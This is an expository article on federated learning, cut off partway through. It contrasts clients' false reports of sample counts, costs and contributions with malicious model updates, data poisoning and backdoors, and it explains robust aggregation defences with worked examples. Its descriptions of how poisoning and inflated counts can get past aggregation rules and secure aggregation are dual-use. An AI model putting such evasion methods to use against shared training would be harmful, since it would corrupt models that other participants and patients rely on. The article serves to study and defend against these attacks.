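# False reports by participants in federated learning, and how they differ from malicious model updates

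## What does a participant tell the server, and what can the server check?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates to improve the model, then sends it out for more training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They proposed it for phones, which hold messages and photographs that their owners may not want to hand over.

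Federated learning is now in wide use. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google, for example, uses it to train next-word prediction for its Gboard phone keyboard. Organisations that cannot pool their records are also interested in it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of hospitals that build diagnostic models together and banks that jointly train fraud detectors.

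The server has to accept much of what clients tell it without checking. A client reports how many records it trained on and, depending on the system, what the work cost, how well the model fits the client's data or how much the client contributed. Some clients have reasons to make false reports. A client can also send an update designed to damage the model, which is a separate problem, although the two overlap in some cases.

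### One round of training

In each round the server selects some clients, sends them the current model and waits while they train. It then aggregates what they return and updates the shared model. According to Avent and colleagues, a model trained on phones typically needs 500 to 10,000 such rounds.

Suppose three hospitals are training a model to read X-rays. Hospital A has 1,000 records, and hospitals B and C have 500 each. The server sends all three the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each hospital runs the model on a small batch of its records, measures how wrong the predictions are (the loss), adjusts the parameters slightly so as to lower the loss, and goes on to the next batch. After one or more passes through its records it returns the altered parameters. The server then averages the three versions by the rule that McMahan and colleagues called federated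 averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is the model that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of records it trained on, and $n$ is the total for all clients in the round. With 2,000 records in all, hospital A gets a weight of 50% and the other two get 25% each. If the hospitals return 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 for some parameter, the new shared value is 0.65, whereas a plain average would give 0.6.

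The server uses these weights because the goal is a model that does well on all 2,000 records together. The average loss over those records equals the sum of the hospitals' average losses, each multiplied by $n_k/n$. Under an unweighted average, a record at hospital B would count twice as much as a record at hospital A.

The pseudocode of McMahan and colleagues uses $n_k$ in the server's formula without showing where the server gets it. In Google's production system, described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), each phone reports a number $n$ for the amount of data it used and sends the change in its parameters already multiplied by $n$. The server adds up the multiplied changes and divides by the sum of the reported numbers. The client therefore both states and applies its own weight. In *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client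 Weighting*, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) conclude that a server cannot rely on these counts, since they come from the clients themselves.

### What clients report

Standard federated averaging needs only one report from each client, the sample count. Systems that pay, select or rank clients may collect several more.

| Report | What it decides | Can the server check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample count | The client's weight in the average | Not directly, since the records stay with the client |
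| Cost, or a bid in an auction | Selection, pay, and in some schemes how much data the server expects | Not directly; the client alone knows what it spent |
| Local loss | The client's weight, in some methods | Partly: the server can test a model on data of its own, but not on the client's |
| Data quality | Selection, and the terms the server offers | Partly, through the effect on the model, if the server has suitable test data |
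| Contribution | The client's score, and any reward tied to the score | Yes, if the server can measure it on suitable test data; otherwise only by comparison with other clients |

A participant may tell the server its costs, which include electricity, computing time, staff and data collection. In the scheme from *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024), each client states its cost per data sample. The server uses that figure to work out how much data the client would have used if it had trained alone, and fines the client for departing from that amount. A higher stated cost leads the server to expect less data. In other systems, clients turn their costs into bids. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes the reverse auction as the most common auction in the field. The server announces that it wants updates, clients bid the price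 at which they would supply them, and the lower bids win.

The local loss is the model's average error on a client's own records. A server might use it to decide which clients should get more weight in the shared model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) presents a method in which a client's weight depends partly on the loss it reports and partly on how closely its update agrees with the others. The server can use this agreement to check the reported loss, but only roughly, because an honest client with unusual data may also send an update that differs from the others.

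Quality is harder to define because it can mean accurate labels, good scans, or patients unlike those the other hospitals see. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya point out that the server does not know its clients' quality levels, computing capacity or data distribution. They present contracts as one response, in which the server offers rewards or reputation scores in return for good performance.

A contribution score measures how much a client improved the shared model. One well-known version, the Shapley value, averages the improvement a client brings over every order in which the clients could have joined. Computing it exactly requires evaluating every combination of clients, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra client. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, write that such scores also need a way to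 verify performance, often a public test set, which many applications lack. In some schemes the clients do the measuring instead, so the score depends on what they report. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) compares three such schemes and finds that in two of them a client can raise its own score by misreporting.

A server can also choose not to ask participants for their sample counts. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) uses an unweighted average because sample counts are hard to verify and false ones might make training fail. The drawback is that a hospital with 50 records then has as much influence as one with 5,000.

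### Why the server cannot simply look

Inspecting a participant's records would directly check its sample count, but it would defeat the purpose of federated learning. Even the updates are sensitive. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) cites work that recovered raw records from updates, or determined whether a particular record was in the training data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model, which commonly has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. Training changes that parameter only if the user typed the word, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words the user recently typed from the parameters that changed.

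Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of all the updates. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

For example, suppose hospitals A, B and C mask their sample counts of 1,000, 500 and 500, and all sums wrap around at 10,000, like a four-digit counter. A and B agree on the number 730, A and C on 410, and B and C on 95. In each pair, the first hospital adds the number to its count and the second subtracts it. Hospital A sends 1,000 + 730 + 410 = 2,140. Hospital B sends 500 − 730 + 95, which wraps around to 9,865, and hospital C sends 500 − 410 − 95, which wraps around to 9,995. The three messages add up to 22,000, which wraps around to 2,000, the true total. The server cannot work out from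 the messages how many records each hospital has. The full protocol does the same for every parameter of the update, and it has further steps for recovering the total when some clients drop out midway.

Federated averaging works under this protocol because it needs only the total of the counts and the total of the multiplied updates, but the server cannot check individual reports. If hospital B had entered 5,000 instead of 500, the server would have seen only a total count of 6,500. The protocol was not designed to catch this. In their 2016 analysis, Bonawitz and colleagues assume that all users follow the rules and examine what a curious server could learn. *DisAgg* (2026) proposes a more efficient version with the same aim, describing a server that learns the aggregate and nothing about any single update.

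Some systems hide less from the server. Google's 2019 design made secure aggregation optional, and the computation it required limited each securely aggregated group to hundreds of users. Without it, the server can see each client's update and count and can compare clients, but it still cannot see their records. Daly and colleagues, drawing on Google's experience, concede that verifying the work done on the client's side "can be difficult". Avent and colleagues raise the possibility of cryptographic proofs that an update has certain properties.

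### Three hospitals or ten million phones

How much a server can infer from comparing clients depends on how similar their data should be. If all 2,000 X-rays were divided among the three hospitals at random, the data would be IID (independent and identically distributed). Each hospital's average loss would then match the overall average, apart from chance variation. Real data is usually non-IID, meaning that its distribution differs between clients. Avent and colleagues list several ways this happens. Some labels occur only in some places (their example is kangaroos, which live in Australia or in zoos). People write the same letter differently or attach different labels to the same thing, and some clients have far more data than others.

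If clients' data were IID, a client that stood out from the rest would look suspicious. With non-IID data, that client may be honest but have unusual data, as a children's hospital might. Robust aggregation has the same problem. It combines updates by a rule, such as the median, so that a minority of bad updates cannot change the result much. Some theoretical work avoids the problem. Bornstein and colleagues, for example, assume that all clients' data are IID and leave the non-IID case to future research.

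What the server can check also depends on the number and kind of clients. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-silo learning, typically among 2 to 100 organisations, from cross-device learning, which can involve up to ten billion phones or other devices. The server can identify an organisation, which may take part in every round, so it can keep a history of the organisation's behaviour, hold it to a contract or perhaps send in an auditor. A phone is anonymous and will probably take part in a given training task only once. Google's system had about ten million active devices a day in 2019, and a typical round used a few hundred of them.

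On phones, the operator's own software computes the update and the count, so a user who wanted to falsify either would have to tamper with the software. Bonawitz and colleagues make that harder with Android's remote attestation, which checks that the device and the application are genuine. They claim only "some protection" from it, and they do not address people who use genuine phones to feed in misleading data. A hospital runs its own machines and can enter whatever it likes. It may also have more reason to enter false information, since participants in cross-silo learning can be business competitors.

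### Two terms from economics

Where checking fails, a server can try to use a truthful mechanism, which is a set of rules and payments under which reporting the truth is each client's best choice. Bornstein and colleagues use a strict version, in which no client can do better by misstating its cost, whatever the other clients do. A mechanism is individually rational if each client does at least as well by taking part as by staying out. Without this property, a scheme with heavy enough fines might prevent false reports only because no clients take part.

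A small auction has both properties. Suppose a server needs one of three hospitals, whose true costs are 10, 14 and 20, and pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid. If all three bid honestly, the hospital with a cost of 10 wins and receives 14. It would have received the same 14 if it had bid 13, and would have lost the job if it had bid 15. The hospital with a cost of 14 could win by bidding 9, but it would then receive 10 and lose 4. Honest bidders never end up worse off than if they had stayed out. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe the general form of this rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which a client's payment depends on its effect on the others and not on its own bid. The guarantee covers only the bid, so the winning hospital could still train on half the records it promised.

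## How does a false report differ from a malicious update?

A false report is a statement a client makes about itself that it knows is untrue, such as an inflated cost or sample count. A malicious update is a model update that a client builds to damage the shared model or plant a chosen behaviour in it, an attack also called model poisoning. In the clearest cases, the two differ in what the client falsifies, what it wants and who is harmed.

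Suppose hospital B wants higher pay or less work, so it claims that each X-ray costs it twice as much to prepare as it really does. The model update it sends is still genuine. The false claim harms whoever pays the bill, as well as the other hospitals, which have to make up for any data that hospital B holds back.

Now suppose that hospital B reports everything truthfully but reverses the sign of every number in its update to make the shared model's predictions worse. The worse model harms everyone who uses it, including patients. A subtler update can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misread only images that carry a mark the attacker chose, such as a pattern of pixels in one corner.

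Bornstein and colleagues distinguish the two by motive. Their clients share the goal of a low loss and "act selfishly rather than maliciously", and they leave malicious updates to other research. In one of their examples, a small hospital belongs to a group training a model to diagnose skin cancer. Collecting more images is hard for the hospital, so it overstates its collection costs and contributes little or nothing. It still receives the finished model, which it plans to use and so has no reason to damage.

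A false report can still harm the model. Bornstein and colleagues use a bound on training error in which one of the two terms is inversely proportional to the total amount of data. If one of ten hospitals with equal amounts of data contributed none, that term would rise by about 11% for all ten. This harm is a side effect of the lie rather than its purpose, but it still affects the other hospitals.

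### Byzantine clients can lie too

Much of the research on malicious updates assumes that some clients are Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything, including whatever is worst for the system. It makes no assumption about what the clients want. The name comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem, which *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes as the difficulty of reaching agreement in a network when some members behave unpredictably.

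Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, give a formal definition. In each round the server sends out the current model $w$, and each client should return its gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and rate at which its loss changes with each parameter. What the server receives from client $j$ is

$$g_j = \begin{cases} \nabla f_j(w) & \text{if client } j \text{ is not Byzantine} \\ \star & \text{if client } j \text{ is Byzantine} \end{cases}$$

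Here $\nabla f_j(w)$ is the true gradient on the client's data, and the star stands for any message, or none. Up to a fixed number of clients can be Byzantine in each round, and they can be different clients each time. Byzantine clients know all the data in the system, the server's program and its random numbers, and they can work together. They cannot alter the data stored on the clients, but "they can lie when communicating with the server".

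Later work still lets Byzantine clients send arbitrary messages but changes other assumptions about them. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) assume that Byzantine clients know less. These clients learn about honest clients' data only from what the server publishes, and they cannot impersonate honest clients or read their messages.

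A participant can be Byzantine without bad intent. In *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) list software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of Byzantine failures, alongside attackers. A hospital whose software scrambles its images without anyone noticing would count as Byzantine, even though it hasn't lied and doesn't intend any harm.

Formally, a client that makes false reports is one kind of Byzantine client, but the early models did not include any reports it could falsify. Chen and colleagues assume that all clients hold equal amounts of data, so the server needs no sample counts, and their model involves no payments. A Byzantine client in that model can falsify only its gradient. In 2020, Portnoy and colleagues let Byzantine clients falsify their sample counts as well, which they say previous work had not considered.

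That extension matters because, in a weighted average, a false count can have the same effect as a false update. In the earlier example, the three hospitals returned 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 for a parameter, and the weighted average was 0.65. If hospital B claims 5,000 records instead of 500, the average falls to about 0.48. Hospital B could get the same result by reporting its true count and sending −0.29 instead of 0.4. But a server that inspects individual updates could flag −0.29 as unusual beside 0.8 and 0.6. The value 0.4 would not stand out, so the server would have to check the count to detect the false report.

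### Cases that fall between the two

Four kinds of behaviour are hard to place on either side of the line.

| Case | What is false | What the client wants | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sample count used for sabotage | The count, and usually the update too | A damaged model | Everyone who uses the model |
| Fabricated update that hides idleness | The update | The shared model without the cost of training | The clients that did the work, and all users if the fake update lowers accuracy |
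| Exaggerated gradient from a competitor | The update | A good model for itself and worse ones for its rivals | The rivals and their customers |
| Poisoned data with honest reports | The training data | Usually a damaged model or a backdoor | Everyone who uses the model, or those whose inputs set off the backdoor |

Portnoy and colleagues tested a single attacker that claimed to hold 10 million samples and returned the server's model with the sign of every parameter reversed. The false count gave this malicious update enough weight to damage the global model.

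A false count can also do harm without a doctored update. In *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) simulated attackers that trained normally on 100 images but claimed 2,500, the number each regular client had. Their updates were poor because they came from so little data, yet the server gave them the same weight as regular clients' updates. Shi and colleagues present this as sabotage, but they also point out that clients may be tempted to be lazy, since all of them receive the same model however much work they do. A lazy client could send the same count and update as a saboteur, so the server could not infer the motive from the message.

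**Fabricated updates.** A free rider receives the shared model while contributing little or nothing to it. If it has skipped training, it may send a made-up update so that the server does not notice. That update is in effect also a false report, since by sending it the client claims to have trained. The free rider has the same motive as the hospital that overstates its costs. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, who classify attacks partly by intent, label free riding "exploitative", meaning that the client seeks personal gain without direct harm, and poisoning "malicious". They add that some free riders send random noise, which lowers the model's accuracy.

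The assumption that clients share a goal holds only if they all use the same model. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that gain both when their own model is accurate and when their rivals' models are not. Such a firm can distort what it sends to the server, then correct for the distortion when the shared result comes back. *FedThief* (2025) describes a similar strategy, where clients upload incorrect parameters and recalculate the correct ones privately.

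Dorner and colleagues attribute this behaviour to competition "rather than maliciousness". That is debatable, because harming others is part of what the firm wants. In their own model, the difference is one of degree. In a simple version, where the clients are estimating an average, each firm's reward is the mean squared error of its rivals' estimates minus $\lambda$ times its own squared error. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the firm's main concern shifts from its own accuracy to spoiling its rivals' results.

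**Poisoned data.** A hospital could relabel its pneumonia scans as healthy, train on them exactly as instructed, and truthfully report that it used 500 records. The update would still teach the model to miss pneumonia. *FL-OA* (2026), which proposes a defence based on outside auditing, counts tampering with training data as a Byzantine attack. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, Byzantine clients cannot tamper with their data, but the defence that Chen and colleagues propose also works if the same number of clients have corrupted data. The server faces much the same problem in both cases, because a Byzantine client can send any message, including an update computed from poisoned data.

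Motive is therefore a poor test for a server to apply, although it is useful for designing rules and payments. Starting with what the client falsified is more practical, because that determines whether the server would have to check a count, a cost, a calculation or the labels on a scan.

### The same behaviour under different names

Papers do not use these terms consistently. Shi and colleagues call false sample counts a new "Byzantine attack". *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) calls a client "malicious" if it manipulates the loss it reports. Even Bornstein and colleagues, who separate selfishness from malice, call participants who lie for selfish reasons "adversarial agents".

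Some papers use terms normally associated with sabotage for behaviour that aims only at money. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a "model poisoning attack" in which clients alter their updates to raise the contribution scores that the server gives them. The attackers want the shared model to stay accurate because their own data is poor and they will benefit from the model. In the paper's example, banks divide the profits from a joint model according to their contributions, so a bank with an inflated score takes a larger share and the others get less. This attack resembles a false cost report more than poisoning in its motive and its victims.

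The word "selfish" can mislead in the opposite direction. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) concerns clients that exchange models directly. Its "selfish clients" send the others specially crafted models to gain an advantage over them. The selfish clients described by Bornstein and colleagues do not send such models.

"Byzantine" has several meanings. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) reserves it for attempts to stop the model from converging, and uses "model poisoning" for attempts to make the model misread certain inputs. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) treats a Byzantine attack as a special case of an untargeted attack, one that aims only to make the model perform worse. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues use the term for a broad category that includes poisoning and backdoors. Zhang and colleagues' classification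 of threats lists Byzantine attacks alongside model poisoning and has no entry for false reports.

A defence against "Byzantine attacks" may have been tested only on altered updates. Shi and colleagues tried four such defences against false sample counts, and the model lost accuracy with all four.

### Why the choice of model matters

A designer who assumes Byzantine clients asks how much damage the system can tolerate. The answer usually takes the form of a limit. Xiang and colleagues show that if $f$ of $n$ clients are Byzantine, with $f$ less than half of $n$, then in the worst case no algorithm can reduce the remaining error below the order of

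$$\frac{f}{n-f}\, G^2$$

The error is the squared size of the honest clients' average gradient at the final model, which would be zero if no small change could improve that model for them. $G$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ from one another. The ratio of Byzantine to honest clients is 0.11 when 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine, and 0.43 when 30 are. Recruiting more clients does not help if the same proportion are Byzantine. If the honest clients had identical gradients, $G$ and the limit would both be zero, because any deviation would be obvious.

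A designer who assumes that clients are selfish tries to make lying unprofitable. Dorner and colleagues aim to prevent manipulation altogether, whereas Byzantine-robust methods try to withstand it. Under a truthful mechanism, clients send accurate updates, so there is no damage to limit. In the settings that Dorner and colleagues analyse, the model learns almost as well as it would under full cooperation. The FACT mechanism of Bornstein and colleagues applies the same approach to costs.

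The two approaches fail in different circumstances. Robust methods generally need most clients to be honest. That is reasonable if an attacker has to break into machines one at a time, but less so if lying is profitable, because any client can lie. Bornstein and colleagues cite a proof by Karimireddy and colleagues that standard federated learning can settle into a state where most rational clients contribute nothing. Dorner and colleagues find that competing clients often have reason to distort their updates so heavily that collaboration becomes useless.

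Limits on model error also don't cover overpayment. A hospital could send a genuine update but report twice its true cost, and the server could then pay it twice what it should without any damage to the model.

Incentives work only on clients that want what the designer thinks they want. Bornstein and colleagues assume that clients do not collude, do not know one another's costs, and all want a good model at low cost. A client that wanted the model to fail more than it wanted to avoid fines could pay them and send whatever it liked.

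## How are malicious updates detected or contained?

A server that sees each client's update has two main ways to protect the shared model. It can use robust aggregation, which limits the influence of a few extreme updates, or it can test each update on its own trusted data. Most of the standard methods date from 2017 to 2021. Work from 2025 and 2026 measures where those methods fail and proposes replacements.

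Suppose five hospitals train a model with a single parameter. Four honest hospitals send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05. The fifth sends −20. The plain average of all five is −3.16, so one hospital has reversed the direction of the model's update. It could have produced any average by choosing a different number.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately, sorts the clients' values and keeps the middle one. The sorted values here are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the fifth hospital had sent −2,000,000.

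For the trimmed mean, the server first estimates how many clients are bad. Call the estimate $\hat f$. For each parameter $j$, the server drops the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$\mathrm{TM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)_j = \frac{1}{n-2\hat f}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_j} x$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients and $\mathcal{X}_j$ is the set of values that remain. With $\hat f = 1$, the server drops −20 and 1.2, and the other three average 1.0. It drops 1.2, an honest value, because an attack could come from either end.

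Both rules handle one parameter at a time. The geometric median treats each client's whole update as a point in space and looks for the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^n \lVert z - x_i \rVert$$

Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary mean, which a distant update pulls harder than a near one. The geometric median uses unsquared distances, so every update pulls equally hard. With one parameter, it is the same as the ordinary median, which is 1.0 in the example. With many parameters there is no simple formula, so the server repeatedly takes a weighted average of the updates, where each weight is one divided by the update's distance from the current estimate. Starting from −3.16 in the example, the first step gives about −0.19, and later steps approach 1.0.

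### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. If up to $f$ of the $n$ clients may be bad, the score of update $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it. The lowest score wins. With five hospitals and one attacker, each update has two neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, the updates 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and −20 scores about 878. The server would therefore use either 1.0 or 1.1 and ignore everything the other hospitals learned. A variant called Multi-Krum reduces that waste by averaging several low-scoring updates.

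Small groups cannot always use these rules. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested them on real medical data from groups of four and six institutions. Krum needs at least $2f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so the group of four cannot use it against even one. Bulyan, which selects updates by Krum and then trims them, needs $4f+3$, or seven for one attacker, so neither group can use it.

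### Clipping

Norm clipping keeps every client's update but limits its size. The server scales any update longer than a limit $\tau$ down to that length, without changing its direction, and then takes the average. With a limit of 1.5, the update of −20 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.54. This is far better than the −3.16 without clipping, but still only about half the honest clients' average.

Centred clipping, from 2021, measures distance from a reference point $c$ instead of from zero. Each step moves that point to a new position $c'$, and the server can repeat the step several times:

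$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - c\rVert}\right)(x_i - c)$$

Norm clipping is a single step of this formula with $c = 0$. Suppose the server instead starts from 1.0 with a radius of 0.5. The fifth hospital's update then counts as a deviation of −0.5 instead of −21. The first step gives 0.94, and further steps settle at 0.925. This removes most of the attacker's influence, but its update still pulls the result in its direction at every step.

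### Testing updates on the server's own data

If the server holds some clean data, it can judge an update by what the update does to the model. Shi and colleagues describe two early methods of this kind, Zeno and FLTrust. Zeno gives each update $u$ a score with two parts, the estimated improvement and a penalty for size:

$$\text{score}(u) = \ell(w) - \ell(w - \gamma u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2$$

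Here $\ell$ is the loss on the server's data, $w$ is the current model, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\rho$ sets the penalty. Suppose the model's loss on the server's X-rays is 0.70. If hospital A's update would lower it to 0.68 and a reversed update would raise it to 0.74, their scores before the penalty are 0.02 and −0.04. The server keeps the highest-scoring updates, so it must still estimate how many clients are bad.

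FLTrust needs no such estimate. The server trains on its clean data to produce an update of its own, $g_0$, and gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score according to the angle between the two:

$$t_i = \max\big(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i$$

An update that points the same way as the server's has a score of 1, one at an angle of 60 degrees has a score of 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more has a score of zero. The server also rescales every update to the same length as its own, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge one. If the server's update in the five-hospital example were 1.0, the −20 would get no weight and the result would be 1.0.

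*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler, recent version. It measures each returned model's loss on the server's data, splits the losses into a low group and a high group, and averages only the models in the low group. The tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and ten clients, five of them malicious. When the malicious clients trained on wrong labels, this method reached 98.4% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for the median and 48.7% for Krum. When they instead reversed the signs of their updates, accuracy was about 10% with the median, no better than guessing among ten digits, but 97.5% with Krum.

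In a simplified version of the method, the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the server's own data. A malicious model is kept only if its loss on that data is no higher than the best honest model's. If the loss on the server's data is always within $\delta$ of the true loss, the chosen model's true loss is at most $2\delta$ above the honest clients' average. This holds even if only one client is honest.

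The difficulty is getting representative data. Kritharakis and colleagues gave the server and all the clients data from the same distribution, but a server whose X-rays all came from adults might score a children's hospital poorly even if the hospital's update was sound. A server could collect more representative records, but Chen, Zhang and Huang point out in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) that those may resemble the clients' private data closely enough to raise the privacy concerns that federated learning is meant to avoid.

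### What the rules take for granted

Rules that compare updates with one another need honest clients to outnumber bad ones. If three of the five hospitals had sent −20, the median would have been −20. A rule's breakdown point, the smallest share of bad clients that can make it fail, cannot exceed one half without outside information. With trusted data, a rule can work without an honest majority.

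Most of these defences also require the server to see individual updates. Under secure aggregation, the server in the example would see only the total, −15.8, and could not tell which hospital was responsible. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that defences can interfere with one another. Secure aggregation hides the evidence that anomaly detection needs, and noise added for privacy can make an honest update harder to distinguish from a weakly poisoned one. The geometric median is a partial exception, because it needs only repeated weighted averages. Shi and colleagues describe a version called RFA that makes just three calls to a secure averaging procedure.

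The remaining assumption, that honest updates resemble one another, is built into the usual definition of robustness. An aggregation rule $A$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every possible group $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\big\lVert A(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \big\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is that group's average. The server does not know which group is the honest one, so the inequality has to hold for all of them. For the honest group, the left side is the squared error of the result, and the right side is a constant times the variance among honest updates. If honest clients all sent the same update, the error would be zero. The more they differ, the less the guarantee is worth.

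### When honest clients disagree

Suppose the four honest hospitals treat very different patients and send −3, 0, 2 and 5.2. Their average is still 1.05. If the attacker adds −20, the median is 0 and the trimmed mean is about −0.33. Both rules exclude the extreme value but miss the honest average by more than 1. The attacker could also send −4, which would look only slightly more unusual than the honest −3.

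According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), most robustness guarantees assume that honest updates cluster tightly around a shared mean. Non-IID data often breaks that assumption.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, tested aggregation rules on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious. They sorted some of the images by digit before distributing them, so that clients had different mixtures of digits, and ran six kinds of attack against each rule. With half of the images sorted, the median's lowest accuracy across the attacks was 86.8%. It fell to 52.8% with 60% sorted and to 9.2% with 70% sorted. The trimmed mean's lowest accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.6% and then to 10.3%.

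Dang and colleagues cite experiments by Zawad and colleagues in which some backdoors became less effective as clients' data grew more varied. But honest and malicious updates also came to look more alike, which weakened defences that relied on telling them apart.

Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack, because they give less influence to honest clients with unusual updates. In Malkani's heart-disease data, the median gave the smallest of four hospitals, with 30 training patients, about half the influence of an equal share. In skin-lesion data from six centres, the client that lost influence was the largest, which held 53% of the images. Accuracy on that data, averaged over the lesion types, was 49.6% with an unweighted average, 49.4% with centred clipping, 44.3% with the median and 23.2% with Krum.

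Weighting by sample count does not solve this, because a weighted median returns the update of any client with more than half of the total weight. When the largest skin centre turned malicious in Malkani's tests, the weighted median returned its update unchanged. A smaller client could gain the same control by overstating its sample count.

Malkani also repeated the training without the attacking hospital, to separate the damage done by the attack from the loss of that hospital's honest data. When the largest skin centre attacked, accuracy under the unweighted median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. Losing the centre's 9,930 images, which no aggregation rule can replace, accounted for 7.5 to 10.4 of those points. The rules had contained most of the attack, which itself accounted for only 2.3 to 3.8 points.

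Researchers have tried to make updates more alike before aggregating them. In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. In bucketing, it averages updates in small random groups. Wang and colleagues found that mixing improved several aggregation rules when up to 60% of the images were sorted by digit, but those rules failed above 80%. Bucketing in pairs can lower a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter, because one malicious update corrupts the average of its pair.

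### Guessing the number of bad clients

The trimmed mean, Krum and Zeno all require an estimate of how many clients are bad, and a server rarely has a good basis for one. Suppose two of the five hospitals each send −20, the others send 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the server trims only one value from each end. One −20 remains, and the trimmed mean is about −5.97.

Chen, Zhang and Huang work out the consequences of a wrong estimate in general. If the estimate $\hat f$ is below the true number $f$, the error can grow without limit. If $\hat f$ is at least $f$, the error that remains after long training is, in the worst case, of the order of

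$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}\, G^2$$

where $G$ again measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. The limit that Xiang and colleagues proved depends on the true number of bad clients, whereas here the server's own caution adds to the error. With 16 clients, four of them bad, the fraction is 0.5 for a correct estimate and 1.4 for an estimate of seven. If no client is bad and the server still guards against seven, it is 0.78 instead of zero.

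Chen, Zhang and Huang tested the trimmed mean with 16 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The bad clients sent random numbers.

| Bad clients | Server's estimate | Accuracy when clients' data differ greatly | Accuracy when clients' data are similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 0 | 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6% | 75.8% |
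| 4 | 7 | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Failing to guard against a single malicious client did much more harm than guarding against three that did not exist, so a server that is unsure how many clients are malicious should choose a high estimate. Overestimating does little harm if clients' data are similar, but if the data differ greatly, it can lower accuracy by more than 20 points even when every client is honest. The median requires no estimate because it always trims as many updates as possible, so it can lose accuracy in the same way.

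### Ignoring distant updates altogether

Wang and colleagues prove that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows quadratically with distance up to the radius $\tau$ and linearly beyond it. They trace one weakness of the method to this loss. Because the loss never levels off, a distant update always affects the result. This error increases with the share of bad clients and with the differences among honest ones, and it builds up from round to round.

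Their replacement is the truncated-quadratic loss, which is flat beyond the radius:

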